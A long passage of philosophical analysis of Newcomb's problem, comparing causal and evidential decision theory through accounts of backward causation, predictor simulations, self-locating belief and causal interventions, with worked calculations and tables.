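Spohn suggests that in Newcomb's problem the decision to one-box causes both the prediction and the act. In a causal graph that includes the decision, every arrow runs forwards in time. If one removes the decision, an arrow from the act to the prediction has to represent the missing common cause. Spohn calls this a "shadow arrow". It looks like backward causation but only means that the two events have the same origin.

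Spohn does not treat every correlation this way. He still advises a person with the smoking gene to go on smoking, as other causal theorists do. He also imagines a case in which the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking. He argues that a rational person who knew this would not have the desire and so would not smoke. Ellery Eells had earlier drawn a graph of Newcomb's problem in which some unknown factor separately influences the prediction and the decision. The tickle defence then applies, so an agent that knows its own decision takes both boxes. A causal agent one-boxes if it accepts Spohn's graph and two-boxes if it accepts Eells's. If it is unsure, its credence in Spohn's graph serves as c, the credence in influence.

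The obvious difficulty is that most players first hear about the boxes after the predictor has made its prediction. Spohn replies that a person can be committed to something without having thought about it, just as people believed there were no polar bears in Africa before anyone asked them. Deliberation may then reveal a decision rather than produce one. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* also arrives at one-boxing, but replaces Spohn's graphs with causal models that include some non-causal knowledge. It presents these models as closer to Nozick's story.

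Viger and colleagues try to repair the weak part by treating the decision as a process that starts at the interview and ends when the person takes the boxes. They compare it to a golf swing, in which the follow-through comes after the ball has left the club and so can't affect its flight. Yet a golfer who plans to stop at impact will keep hitting bad shots, because nobody can make the first half of a good swing without the second. A rational person's beliefs, desires and choices also have to fit together over time. The predictor detects the early part of the process, and someone who wouldn't follow through on one-boxing wouldn't have seemed like a one-boxer to the predictor.

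Neal objects that both accounts conflict with common sense, since people can reconsider an earlier view and reach a quite different conclusion. Viger and colleagues expect players to change their minds, perhaps several times, but think the predictor foresees this. They discuss a player who convinces herself that she will one-box, infers that she must have convinced the predictor too, and then takes both boxes. Her early state would have contained signs of the last-minute switch, so the predictor would have left the opaque box empty.

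That answer keeps the predictor reliable, but the late change of mind still has no influence over the box. If a passer-by grabs the golfer's arm just after impact, the ball flies on as before. Viger and colleagues themselves say that the final choice does not cause the million to be in the box and only reveals what sort of person the player is. A causal agent could accept all of this and still take both boxes if it thinks that only the last step is left to choose. If it thinks it is choosing the whole process, from the interview onwards, it takes one box. To predict its choice, an observer would need to know what the agent thinks its options are, as well as what it believes about the predictor.

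Viger and colleagues do think two-boxing is right for a friend who takes over from a player who falls ill, because the predictor never examined the friend. An evidential agent would also one-box as the original player and two-box as the friend, since the friend's choice is no evidence about the prediction, so the substitution wouldn't reveal which rule a player follows.

### Influencing the past

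Some players may literally believe in backward causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* notes that physicists and philosophers sometimes invoke it to explain quantum entanglement, in which measurements on distant particles are correlated in ways that are hard to explain by ordinary causes. But Bourne and Caddick Bourne report that Newcomb himself argued that an "antitelephone" for sending messages into the past was impossible, because it would make contradictions possible.

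Schmidt (1998), in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, tries to show that a choice could influence the past without any exotic physics. On the morning of their birthday, a player finds a £1,000 cheque on the kitchen table next to a box that looks empty. Dwarfs far smaller than any particle known to science have put a second cheque in the box, too small for any human instrument to detect. Their universe is deterministic, and by measuring the particles in the player's body they can predict human behaviour up to 24 hours ahead without ever making a mistake. They write £1,000,000 on the tiny cheque if they predict that the player will leave the £1,000 on the table, and £0 if not.

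Schmidt concedes that no matter or energy travels into the past in this story, and that an earlier arrangement of particles causes both the prediction and the choice. But he argues that in a deterministic universe every pair of events has a common cause in some earlier state, so a common cause can't show that one event doesn't cause the other. To support the view that the choice influences the prediction, he says that leaving the £1,000 is a means of getting the million, and that people would hold players responsible for the results of their choices. He imagines robots that kill a dwarf whenever they predict that the player will take the £1,000. If a player knew this and took the money anyway, Schmidt thinks a court would convict the player of causing the death.

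The court case is not decisive, because a judge could punish the player for being willing to let a dwarf die without holding that the choice took a life in the past. Neal finds no backward causation, in the ordinary sense, in the story. He also objects that the dwarfs allow only one minute for the choice, which is too little time for anyone to think through Schmidt's argument.

Schmidt thinks the answer depends on what the description is for. A dwarf technician would say that the particles caused both events, while the player would naturally say that leaving the cheque caused the million. Two causal agents could therefore agree about every particle and every date and still choose differently, because only one counts leaving the cheque as a cause. Asking them how the predictor works wouldn't reveal this difference.

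### News from the future

A predictor might also succeed because information travels back from the future. Bourne and Caddick Bourne examine two arguments that causal agents in such cases should choose as evidential agents do.

Nikk Effingham discusses a time traveller at an archaeological dig who sees the next day's newspaper. It reports that a person with one thumb will find a statue. Everyone at the dig seems to have both thumbs, the traveller would rather find the statue than keep both of theirs, and hedge clippers are within reach. Effingham thinks that even a causal agent should cut off a thumb. He supports this with a bet on whether a time traveller will kill his own grandfather before his parent's birth. Nobody should bet on success, because something is bound to go wrong even if the gun is good and the traveller is determined. Effingham concludes that rational agents should accept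 "if he tried, he would fail", even if only an extraordinary accident could stop him. He argues that in time-travel cases an outcome can depend on a choice in this way without any physical process connecting them.

Bourne and Caddick Bourne reply that this doesn't justify using the clippers, because someone else could lose a thumb and find the statue. To rule that out, the traveller would have to know that everyone else keeps both thumbs, but that fact and the newspaper report together already imply that the traveller finds the statue. The traveller might as well hope to find it and regret that they will somehow lose a thumb.

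In Price's example, God offers a player an opaque box that will contain £1,000,000 if a fair coin lands tails at midnight and nothing if it lands heads. The player may also take a visible £1,000. Satan, who has a crystal ball, reveals that the coin lands tails in 99 per cent of cases when people take only the opaque box, and heads in 99 per cent of cases when they take both. Price thinks the player should take only the opaque box. He argues that causal theorists are badly placed to disagree, because Lewis allowed reliable news from the future to override a coin's known chances when an agent sets its credences. Price would revise the concept of causation so that the choice counts as influencing the coin. Bourne and Caddick Bourne answer that a causal agent can keep to the known chances and take both boxes, which they think would look absurd but not be irrational.

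Lewis was less sure. In a 1982 letter he considered a knight who can greatly improve his chances in battle by spending everything he has on armour. The knight then learns through a trustworthy report from the future that he will survive, but not whether he bought the armour. Lewis wrote that he had "no idea" whether buying it would be rational and saw excellent reasons both ways. If one of the founders of CDT couldn't say what a causal agent should do, an observer would learn very little about the knight's rule for choosing from his purchase.

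Bourne and Caddick Bourne consider a predictor that receives an accurate record, from the future, of how many boxes the player takes. They argue that a causal agent could still decide on two. If the million is there, some accident will stop the player from taking both boxes, but at least the player will have tried. They accept that a causal agent could also choose one box. But an agent that uses the causal formula and believes in the record will take one box. Let f be the chance that an accident leaves someone who decides on two boxes with only the opaque one. Deciding on two is then worth fM + (1 − f)T, which is less than the M from deciding on one whenever f is below 1. The case for two boxes assumes that the contents don't depend on what the player takes, but the record from the future makes them depend on it.

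### Betting on entangled particles

*Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (Cavalcanti, 2009) describes a game that physicists could run, in which a causal agent's beliefs about influence would affect its winnings. Alice and a partner in a distant city each have a row of sealed boxes with a red and a green button. Pressing a button releases a marble marked +1 or −1. The host multiplies the numbers from each matching pair of boxes and averages the products for each combination of button colours. He then adds the averages for red-red, red-green and green-red and subtracts the average for green-green. Alice wins a million dollars if the total exceeds 2.8, or she can decline to play and take 1,000 dollars.

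If each box already contains a numbered marble for each button, and the numbers are independent of which buttons the players press, the total can't exceed 2 on average. Call Alice's numbers a and a′ and her partner's b and b′. The total for one pair is a(b + b′) + a′(b − b′). One bracket is always zero and the other is 2 or −2. Entangled particles, with measurements in place of buttons, give about 2.83.

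Cavalcanti lists four causal accounts of this result. If one measurement influences the distant particle, or the choice of measurement influences the past, a causal agent's probabilities match those of quantum mechanics, so the agent plays. If the correlations have no cause at all, or if past events fixed both the particles' properties and the experimenters' choices, the causal agent expects at most 2 and declines. All four accounts predict the same results, so playing repeatedly can't show which is true.

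Let e be the agent's credence in the two accounts without influence. Cavalcanti calculates that the agent expects a total of at most 2e + 2.83(1 − e), which is below 2.83 for any e above zero. He concludes that the host can always set the winning mark so that the agent declines a bet it would almost certainly win. This conclusion assumes that different accounts could apply to different pairs of boxes. An agent that thinks a single account applies to all the pairs thinks the total will be either about 2.83 or at most 2. If e is 0.1, it believes it has a 90 per cent chance of winning a million dollars, so it plays.

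Cavalcanti gets the result he wants if the payment rises with the total. Suppose a ticket pays $1,000 times the total. An evidential agent that trusts quantum mechanics will pay up to $2,828 for it, but a causal agent with e = 0.1 will pay at most $2,746. Refusing the ticket at $2,800 is therefore evidence that the agent doesn't follow EDT, provided it accepts the quantum predictions and cares only about expected money. An agent that buys the ticket may still follow CDT, and the purchase isn't evidence otherwise, because a causal agent that is certain of influence will pay as much as an evidential one.

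### Whether a perfect record is evidence of influence

A causal agent might begin almost certain that its choice has no influence, then change its mind after seeing how accurate the predictor has been. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, described a being that, as far as the player knew, had never been wrong about the player's choices. Cavalcanti argues that such a record can't change an agent's causal beliefs if those beliefs already led the agent to expect that record. No record can change the mind of an agent that gives influence a probability of exactly zero.

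Suppose instead that a causal agent gives backward causation a probability of one in a million. Otherwise it believes in an ordinary predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make. Assume that backward causation would make every prediction correct, that the games are independent and that the reports are honest. Each success then has a likelihood of 1 under backward causation and 0.99 under ordinary prediction. After n successes in a row:

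odds on backward causation = (1/999,999) × (1/0.99)ⁿ

After 1,000 successes, the odds have grown by a factor of about 23,000 and the agent's credence in backward causation is about 0.023. This is above the 0.001 threshold, so the agent takes one box. The credence first exceeds the threshold after 688 successes. But if backward causation also worked only 99 per cent of the time, each success would be equally likely under both hypotheses, and the credence would stay at one in a million however many successes the agent saw.

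The calculation so far leaves out the possibility of an ordinary predictor that never fails, like the dwarfs as their technician describes them. A perfect record supports that explanation exactly as much as backward causation. The agent might also suspect that a host always changes the box after the choice. The table adds these possibilities one at a time, with prior probabilities chosen for illustration.

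| Explanations the agent considers, besides the 99 per cent predictor | Credence in influence after 1,000 successes | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Backward causation (1 in 1,000,000) | 0.023 | One box |
| The same, and a flawless ordinary predictor (1 in 1,000) | 0.00096 | Both boxes |
| The same, and a host who changes the box afterwards (1 in 10,000) | 0.088 | One box |

In the second row, no record is long enough to make the agent take one box. The flawless ordinary predictor starts out and stays 1,000 times as probable as backward causation, so the credence in influence can never rise above 1 in 1,001, just short of the threshold. An agent that instead gave the flawless predictor a prior of 1 in 10,000 would reach a credence in influence of about 0.007 after 1,000 successes and take one box. In the third row, the agent takes one box almost entirely because it suspects the host, and backward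 causation accounts for only about 1 per cent of its credence in influence.

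## A causal agent that may be inside the predictor's simulation

A causal agent can take one box without suspecting cheating or backward causation if it thinks it may be a simulation that the predictor is running to find out what the real person will do. A simulation chooses before the predictor fills the boxes, so its choice can causally influence their contents.

In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to measure a person's brain in detail and simulate them thinking about the boxes, because almost any memory or inclination can affect what a person does. According to functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, such a simulation would be conscious. It would have the person's memories and seem to itself to be standing in front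 of two boxes. Anyone deciding what to take therefore can't tell whether they are the person or the simulation.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson independently published the same solution in 2005, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. In his example, the chooser thinks of a summer camp, a counsellor called Andrew and a candy bar, counts 27 letters in the names, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To predict this choice, a predictor must also predict the stray memories behind it. Aaronson calls such a prediction "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can make it can also predict everything else about the person. Choosers can't find out whether they are real by pinching themselves, because the simulation does the same.

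Neal adds that the chooser can no longer rely on the friend who sees into the opaque box and advises taking both. If the chooser is the simulation, the friend may not be there, and a friend who is there and understands the situation will recommend taking only the opaque box.

### What each choice is worth

In his 2026 paper, Neal gives the dollar amount the real person receives, depending on whether the chooser is the real person or the simulated one and on what the other does.

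| Who is choosing | What the other one does | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real person | The simulation took one box | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | −1,000 |
| The real person | The simulation took both | 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| The simulation | The real person will take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| The simulation | The real person will take both | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

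Two-boxing is no longer better in every case. The gain depends only on who is choosing, so a causal agent can ignore what the other one does. Let w now stand for its credence that it is the simulation. Then:

U(one-boxing) − U(two-boxing) = wM − (1 − w)T

The agent takes one box when wM exceeds (1 − w)T, which at the standard payoffs means when w is above about 0.001. Neal sets w at 0.5 because nothing the agent knows favours either possibility, and one-boxing is then worth $499,500 more than two-boxing.

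An evidential agent in this position also takes one box. Neal calculates its expected gain as 999,000 dollars times the predictor's reliability, which is about twice the causal agent's gain if the predictor is nearly perfect. Neal explains that there are two choosers, whose choices each account for 499,500 dollars, and the evidential agent also counts what its choice suggests about the other chooser. Because both rules recommend one box, taking one box when the predictor is known to use simulations doesn't show which rule the chooser follows.

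Raising the visible sum doesn't help much either. With 900,000 dollars in the transparent box, a causal agent that believes in ordinary influence has to be about 92 per cent sure of it to take one box. An agent that suspects it is the simulation needs a w of only 0.474, because it gives up the visible money only if it is the real person. At w = 0.5, it keeps taking one box until the visible sum reaches a million.

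### What the chooser has to believe and want

The argument assumes that the simulation has experiences. Someone who thinks it would be a "zombie", which behaves like a person but feels nothing, can infer from their own experience that they are real. Neal says they should treat the simulation like any other statistical method, such as sorting people into categories, and a causal agent who does so takes both boxes.

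The simulation must also care what the real person receives. It will presumably stop existing soon after it chooses, so it has no use for money. If it is indifferent to the real person's payoff, the million-dollar gains in the table drop to zero, and two-boxing is better by (1 − w)T, or 500 dollars at w = 0.5. An equally indifferent evidential agent still takes one box, for the usual reason, so the two rules disagree again.

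However, a causal agent takes both boxes only if the simulation is almost totally indifferent to how much money the real person receives. Suppose that the chooser, if it is the simulation, values each dollar the real person receives at k dollars. At w = 0.5, the agent takes one box whenever k is above 0.001. Neal finds complete indifference bizarre, because the simulation's thoughts are nearly identical to the real person's and it can never be sure that it isn't that person. He also thinks that someone who cared only about "me" in such a narrow sense wouldn't care about their own future self. In 2006 he suggested avoiding the question by supposing that the person had always meant to give the money to charity, so that the simulation and the real person both want the charity to have it.

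Aaronson discussed the same assumption in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* after a reader asked what the simulation would find in its box. He replied that it didn't matter, because the chance of being the simulation should affect what people do but not whose winnings they care about. He also noticed a conflict with a puzzle by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which Dr Evil learns that he may be a clone. The proposed solution to that puzzle depends on the clone having interests of its own. Aaronson suggested that the cases might differ because Newcomb's problem doesn't specify what the simulation wants, so it might get the same reward as the real person or the opposite one.

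The last assumption is that the chooser gives some credence to being real and some to being simulated. If w is zero, a causal agent prefers two-boxing by the full 1,000 dollars. Telling the chooser that it is real doesn't reduce w to zero, because the simulation may be told the same thing. Suppose the real person is always told this, the simulation is told it with probability a, and the chooser started from even odds. Then w becomes a/(1 + a), and a causal agent still takes one box if a is above 0.001.

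A predictor also has a good reason to give the simulation the same assurance. If only the real person received it, the simulation could infer that it was simulated and take one box, while the real person took both and got $1,001,000. The prediction would then be wrong. An assurance can change a causal agent's choice only if the agent trusts that no simulation would hear it.

### When the predictor simulates only some people

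Neal assumes that the chooser knows how the predictor works. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time. It tosses a coin for each person. On tails it simulates them, and on heads it fills the box or leaves it empty at random. The value of w then depends on a disputed question about self-locating belief, meaning belief about which of several similar observers one is.

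The dispute comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of the other waking. "Halfers" say that she learns nothing about the coin by waking, since she was going to wake either way. By the same reasoning, a chooser facing the boxes should give tails a probability of 1/2 and split it equally between being the person and being the simulation, so w is 1/4. "Thirders" count observers, and on average there are equal numbers of real people after heads, real people after tails and simulations after tails, so w is 1/3.

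At the standard payoffs, the dispute doesn't change the choice. A halfer expects to gain $249,250 by one-boxing, and a thirder expects to gain $332,667. A causal agent who is a halfer will take one box if they think the chance that the predictor uses a simulation is above about 1 in 500. For a thirder, the threshold is about 1 in 1,000.

A causal agent switches to two boxes when the visible sum passes about 333,000 dollars if it is a halfer, and 500,000 if it is a thirder. An evidential agent that accepts the 75 per cent figure as stated and ignores simulations also switches at 500,000. An experimenter who varied the visible sum could therefore tell this evidential agent from the halfer but not from the thirder.

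### Several noisy simulations

A predictor that can't measure a brain perfectly might run several simulations with small random differences and predict the choice that most of them make. Neal shows that the best policy may then be to randomize, with a very small chance of taking both boxes.

Neal's example has three simulations. Suppose that the real person and the simulations all take one box with the same probability p, and that the simulations' random choices are independent. If the chance of taking both boxes is 1 in 6,000, the real person gains about 17 cents on average from the visible money. They lose the million only if at least two of the simulations take both boxes, which reduces the average payoff by about 8 cents. This is roughly the best choice of p, about 0.99983, and its expected payoff is about $1,000,000.08. Neal admits that the gain is tiny, but he uses it to argue against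 treating the person and the simulations as one chooser who must always act alike.

The choice looks different from the inside. With three simulations and one person, w is 3/4. One-boxing costs the chooser 1,000 dollars if they are the real person, an expected loss of 250. If they are a simulation, their vote matters only when the other two disagree, so:

U(one-boxing) − U(two-boxing) = −(1/4)T + (3/4) × 2p(1 − p)M

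At Neal's value of p the two terms cancel, so the chooser is indifferent between the options and willing to choose at random. But a causal agent who is certain that all the others will take one box prefers two boxes by 250 dollars, because its own vote can't change the majority.

The same is true if the chooser is certain that all its copies will take both boxes. A causal agent with this expectation has no reason to take only one, so the real person leaves with 1,000 dollars. Two causal agents could agree about how the predictor works and how likely they are to be simulations, and still choose differently because they expect different choices from their copies.

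### Taylor's result

*In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Jessica Taylor, 2016) proves a general result about what causal agents do when they may be one of several copies. It considers an agent that may have to act several times and has no memory, so it relies only on what it sees at the moment. Newcomb's problem fits this description if the predictor runs a copy of the agent, because the agent then chooses once as the copy and once as the real participant, and sees the same boxes both times.

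Taylor compares updateless decision theory (UDT) with CDT combined with the self-indication assumption (SIA). A UDT agent chooses the policy with the highest expected payoff over the whole game, as judged from the start, and follows it. SIA here means thirding, so the agent's credence that it is in a given situation is proportional to how often it expects to be there. Taylor proves that a CDT agent with SIA never has a reason to depart from a policy chosen by UDT, provided it expects to follow that policy everywhere else.

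To see why, suppose the agent becomes slightly more likely to take one action wherever it sees the boxes. The expected payoff of the whole game changes by the gain from that action in each situation, multiplied by how often the situation occurs and summed over all situations. A causal agent with SIA computes the same sum, divided by the total number of times it expects to act. If the sum is positive, the agent wants to change its policy, but then the original policy wasn't the best one.

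The reverse doesn't hold. With three simulations, always taking both boxes satisfies CDT with SIA but is a terrible policy. Taylor compares this to a team whose members have settled on a poor plan that none of them can improve by acting alone. A commenter on the post traced the result to a 1997 paper by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein about a driver who can't remember which exits he has passed.

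### Predictors that do not simulate

One of Aaronson's readers objected that the predictor only has to forecast which boxes a person takes, and may need to model only a small part of the brain to do it. Aaronson replied that people can base the choice on any memory they like, as his chooser did. Another reader doubted that people can do this, given their limited powers of thought.

The first reader also pointed out that if the simulation argument became famous, the predictor could check whether a person knew and accepted it, without simulating them. If everyone accepted the argument, the opaque box would always be full and taking both boxes would be better. Aaronson later answered that predictors would then become lazy, some people would exploit them, and the share of two-boxers would settle above zero.

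This objection is strong for most versions of the problem, because ordinary statistics can make a predictor accurate enough for an evidential agent to take one box. Neal agrees, and defends the simulation argument only for near-perfect predictors, such as one with a reliability of 0.9999. In 2006 he challenged anyone who disagreed to suggest how a predictor could be that accurate without simulation or backward causation. A causal agent that accepted Neal's position would take one box if the predictor were near-perfect and both if it were mediocre, as Holt said he would when comparing a genie with a human statistician.

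Low reliability doesn't rule out simulation, though. Neal points out that a careless assistant might misfill the boxes after an accurate simulation, and the chooser would still have no way of knowing whether they were the real person or the simulated one.

Cooper and colleagues try to extend the argument to predictors that run no simulation. They suggest that an agent might identify with anything that acts exactly as it does, including the prediction in the predictor's mind. They describe the prediction as a function of the agent's probability of taking one box. If the prediction changes smoothly with that probability, they show how to assign self-locating beliefs that make CDT compatible with the best advance policy. If the prediction can jump suddenly, this approach sometimes fails. They prove that in at least one such problem, no theory of self-locating belief works if it meets two modest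 conditions: it gives some credence to being an exact copy whenever one might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't occur.

Their method starts from the policy and looks for beliefs that would justify it. This is a sensible way to find out what CDT can accommodate, but it gives an agent little reason to hold those beliefs. Someone who knows that the predictor looked up their birthplace in a table would need a good argument to believe they might be an entry in that table. An observer who too readily assumes that agents hold such beliefs could explain almost any one-boxing as CDT.

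### Copies that want money only for themselves

Critics of CDT also deny that uncertainty about who one is answers their objections to it. Suppose two identical computer programs, far apart and with the same inputs, each have to choose between sending the other a million dollars and keeping a thousand. Each wants money only for itself. They are bound to make the same choice, and both do much better if they send the million. A causal agent keeps the thousand, and being unsure which program it is makes no difference, because neither program's choice can affect what the other sends it. The critics think keeping the thousand is plainly wrong. They also say their confidence in one-boxing comes from the predictor's success and would be just as strong if they knew they were not in a simulation.

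Neal accepts the causal verdict in a similar case. Two embezzlers can each either leave in place a million-dollar payment to the other or redirect a thousand dollars to themselves. Neal thinks each should take the thousand, given that they care only about their own money.

Cooper and colleagues find beliefs that let a causal agent cooperate with a twin, but only by giving the copies a shared goal. In their example, Dorothea has a credence of 6/7 that she is a simulation in her twin's mind, and the simulation wants whatever is best for Dorothea. Even then, CDT permits three policies. She can cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which is the best possible policy, cooperate with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst, or never cooperate.

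If we know an agent cares only about its own money, the simulation argument can't explain why it sends the million. Sending it would be much better evidence against CDT than one-boxing, though the agent might still believe in some other kind of influence.

### Exact copies of an AI

Neal doubts that anyone could simulate a human being perfectly. Quantum physics doesn't allow exact copying of an unknown physical state without disturbing the original, and a choice may depend on small details of memory or timing. He thinks a close simulation is probably possible in principle but would sometimes choose differently from the person.

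An AI running on an ordinary digital computer doesn't present this difficulty, because its data can be copied exactly. If its surroundings are also artificial, for example with no video from outside, a predictor could run a duplicate in the same surroundings on a faster computer. The predictor would then know the AI's choice before the original started to deliberate. The AI would have a concrete reason to wonder whether it was the original or the duplicate, much as a language model may wonder whether it is in a test.

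Neal leaves open whether an AI should choose as a human would. He isn't sure whether two computers running the same program in identical surroundings produce two conscious beings. If they do, he asks whether one computer that performs every step twice to catch errors also produces two. If they produce only one, he asks whether a barely visible difference in colour between the two computers' surroundings would be enough to produce a second.

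How a causal agent should describe its options depends on whether it and its simulation are two beings or one. If they are two, the agent has to divide its credence between being the real one and being the simulated one, and the formula with w applies. If a single being is choosing in both places, its decision determines both whether the box is filled and which boxes are taken. A causal agent that saw itself this way would compare a million dollars with a thousand and take one box, even if it was certain that it was real.

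## The view that the two rules differ only in beliefs about causes

If a decision rule is separate from an agent's beliefs, an evidential agent and a causal agent with the same beliefs can still choose differently. Some philosophers deny that it is separate. They think everyone follows the same rule, and that people who take one box disagree with people who take both about the causes at work when someone makes a choice. If they are right, an observer who knew everything an agent believed would have nothing more to learn about its rule.

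### Causal graphs and interventions

The best version of this view comes from causal modelling, which uses causal graphs to work out what would happen if somebody changed a variable. A causal graph also limits which variables can be correlated. Stern explains this limit, the Causal Markov Condition, in *The Chances of Choices*. Two variables are statistically independent unless one causes the other, they have a common cause, or somebody has already learned about an effect they share.

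Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, gives a medical example. Suppose people who take a certain substance get a disease less often. The explanation may be that people who worry about their health both take the substance and exercise, and only the exercise protects them. In that case, taking the substance is evidence that someone will avoid the disease, but it doesn't help them avoid it. An experimenter could check this by paying some people to take the substance and giving others a placebo. The payment is an intervention because it comes from outside and determines who takes the substance, whatever their attitude to their health. If this explanation is right, the people in the experiment who take the substance will get the disease as often as those who don't.

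### One formula, two ideas of choosing

Meek and Glymour (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, applied this distinction to Newcomb's problem. They proposed that both camps value an option as EDT does, by its expected payoff given that the agent takes it, but differ over what "takes it" means. An evidential agent supposes that it one-boxes, while a causal agent supposes that it intervenes to one-box, because it thinks of deciding as an intervention on its own behaviour. Stern, in *Decision and Intervention*, quotes their claim that the difference "does not turn on any difference in normative principles". Meek and Glymour don't say which camp is right about whether people intervene.

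Schwarz's graph of Newcomb's problem adds the agent's disposition to the standard graph, with one arrow from the disposition to the prediction and another to the choice. As an invented example, suppose an agent thinks it 70 per cent likely that it has a disposition to one-box. The disposition settles the choice, and the predictor reads the disposition correctly 99 times in 100. The agent then has the following credences.

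| | Box full | Box empty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent one-boxes | 0.693 | 0.007 | 0.700 |
| The agent two-boxes | 0.003 | 0.297 | 0.300 |
| Total | 0.696 | 0.304 | 1.000 |

If the agent supposes only that it one-boxes, it uses the first row. The box is full with probability 0.693/0.700 = 0.99, so one-boxing is worth 990,000 dollars. The same calculation with the second row gives 11,000 dollars for two-boxing.

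If the agent instead assumes that it is intervening, it takes its choice to be set by something unconnected with its disposition. Its choice is then no evidence about its disposition or the prediction, so the probability of a full box is 0.696 for both options. The expected value is $696,000 for one-boxing and $697,000 for two-boxing. The same formula therefore gives both textbook answers, depending only on whether the agent assumes that it is intervening.

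Meek and Glymour's account of the dispute is attractive because it lets two-boxers accept David Papineau's defence of the evidential formula. Stern quotes Papineau as saying that everybody presumably wants it to be probable that they will get what they want. The account also explains why more evidence of the predictor's success doesn't persuade two-boxers, since the predictor's record with ordinary behaviour doesn't bear on behaviour that comes from an intervention.

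### What a two-boxer would have to believe

However, few people facing the boxes have reason to think they are intervening. Stern admits that someone who thinks so must believe the predictor can't foresee their choice, even though it foresees other people's and they have no reason to think they are an exception.

Stern (2019) argues that agents can reasonably be partly confident that they are intervening, and that Meek and Glymour's advice doesn't cover such agents. Suppose the agent in the example has a credence of 0.5 that it is intervening, whichever choice it makes. If it simply averages the two cases, it expects 843,000 dollars from one-boxing and 354,000 from two-boxing. It takes both boxes only if it is more than 99.898 per cent sure that it is intervening. An evidential agent would need to be equally sure that the predictor is tossing a coin, because a predictor that reads dispositions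 can only guess at a choice that doesn't come from one.

Two-boxers have a reply that doesn't require them to be confident that they are intervening. Stern describes it as the claim that standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, and that a choice is genuine only if nothing else in the situation causes it. On this view, someone who thinks they are probably not intervening should still choose as if they were.

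I think this reply rescues two-boxing but gives up the claim that the camps differ only about causes. Suppose two agents both have a credence of 0.5 that they are intervening. One averages the two cases and one-boxes, while the other ignores the case in which it isn't intervening and two-boxes. They agree about the predictor, the boxes and the causes of their own behaviour. Stern would say they disagree about what counts as a genuine choice. That could be called a difference in belief, but the belief is about which possibilities a rational agent should consider, which is very close to what people normally mean by a decision rule.

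### Choices that are not interventions

Schwarz objects that an intervention may not be available. In the example above, the agent's disposition settles what it does, and the predictor goes wrong only because it sees the disposition imperfectly. Nothing outside the disposition sets the choice, so there is no intervention for the agent to suppose, but it still has to decide what to take. Denying that it has a real choice would imply that real choices require a strong form of free will, which people may not have. Almost nobody attributes such free will to robots, yet many researchers study decision theory because they want to program them.

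Sometimes interventions do occur but have nothing to do with deciding. Schwarz imagines that the predictor's mistakes come from random electromagnetic fluctuations in people's muscles, which occasionally move a hand towards the wrong box. These twitches are interventions in the technical sense, because they are independent of the agent's disposition. An agent that followed Meek and Glymour's advice would work out how well it does when its arm twitches, but it has no control over the twitches, and they don't depend on what it believes or wants.

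A defender could answer that the agent only has to imagine an intervention. Stern reads Meek and Glymour as treating "not intervening" as what actually happens and interventions as hypothetical. But the agent then gives intervening a probability of zero, so the usual definition of conditional probability would require dividing by zero. Stern concludes that the agent is asking what would be likely given a hypothetical act rather than its actual one, which is how causal theorists have always reasoned. Huber argues in *Intervening is Conditioning* that one can treat the probabilities that follow an intervention as conditional probabilities of a certain kind. Even if Huber is right about the mathematics, an agent that merely imagines intervening doesn't believe that it is intervening, so this version of the view no longer explains two-boxing by a difference in belief.

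### How a harmless intervention can look like evidence

Schwarz's remaining objection, which he credits to Stern, is the most damaging because it applies even if everything Meek and Glymour assume is true. Their formula still gives the wrong answer when the agent is certain that it is intervening and that its intervention has no effect on the outcome.

Stern gives an everyday example of how this can happen. Two meteorologists estimate the chances of rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai, and both treat the two as unconnected. The pessimist gives each a chance of 0.8, and the optimist gives each 0.4. Someone in New Orleans has no idea which forecaster is right, so their credence in bad air in Shanghai is 0.6. Then they see rain outside. The rain has no connection with Shanghai, but it is evidence about which forecaster to trust. It makes the pessimist twice as likely as the optimist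 to be right, so the person's credence in bad air should rise to about 0.67.

Schwarz's version concerns smoking and cancer, but it works equally well with boxes. Let I be the event that the agent intervenes to one-box, with an intervention to two-box as the alternative, and let O be the event that the box is full. The agent gives even odds to two hypotheses about the objective chances:

- On H1, I and O each have a chance of 0.9.
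- On H2, I and O each have a chance of 0.1.

On both hypotheses I and O are independent. Before choosing, the agent's credence in a full box is:

Cr(O) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5

Its credence that it will intervene to one-box is also 0.5, by the same sum. Now the agent supposes that it does. Because H1 made this much more likely, its credence in H1 changes:

Cr(H1 | I) = (0.9 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.9

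Its credence in H2 falls to 0.1. Within each hypothesis, the chance of a full box is the same as before, so:

Cr(O | I) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If the agent instead supposes that it intervenes to two-box, the same steps give 0.18. By Meek and Glymour's formula, at the standard payoffs, one-boxing is worth 820,000 dollars and two-boxing 181,000. The agent takes one box, even though it is sure that its choice is an intervention and has no influence on the box. A causal agent with these beliefs takes both, because it expects 500,000 dollars from one box and 501,000 from two. So believing that one is intervening isn't enough to make an evidential agent choose like a causal one.

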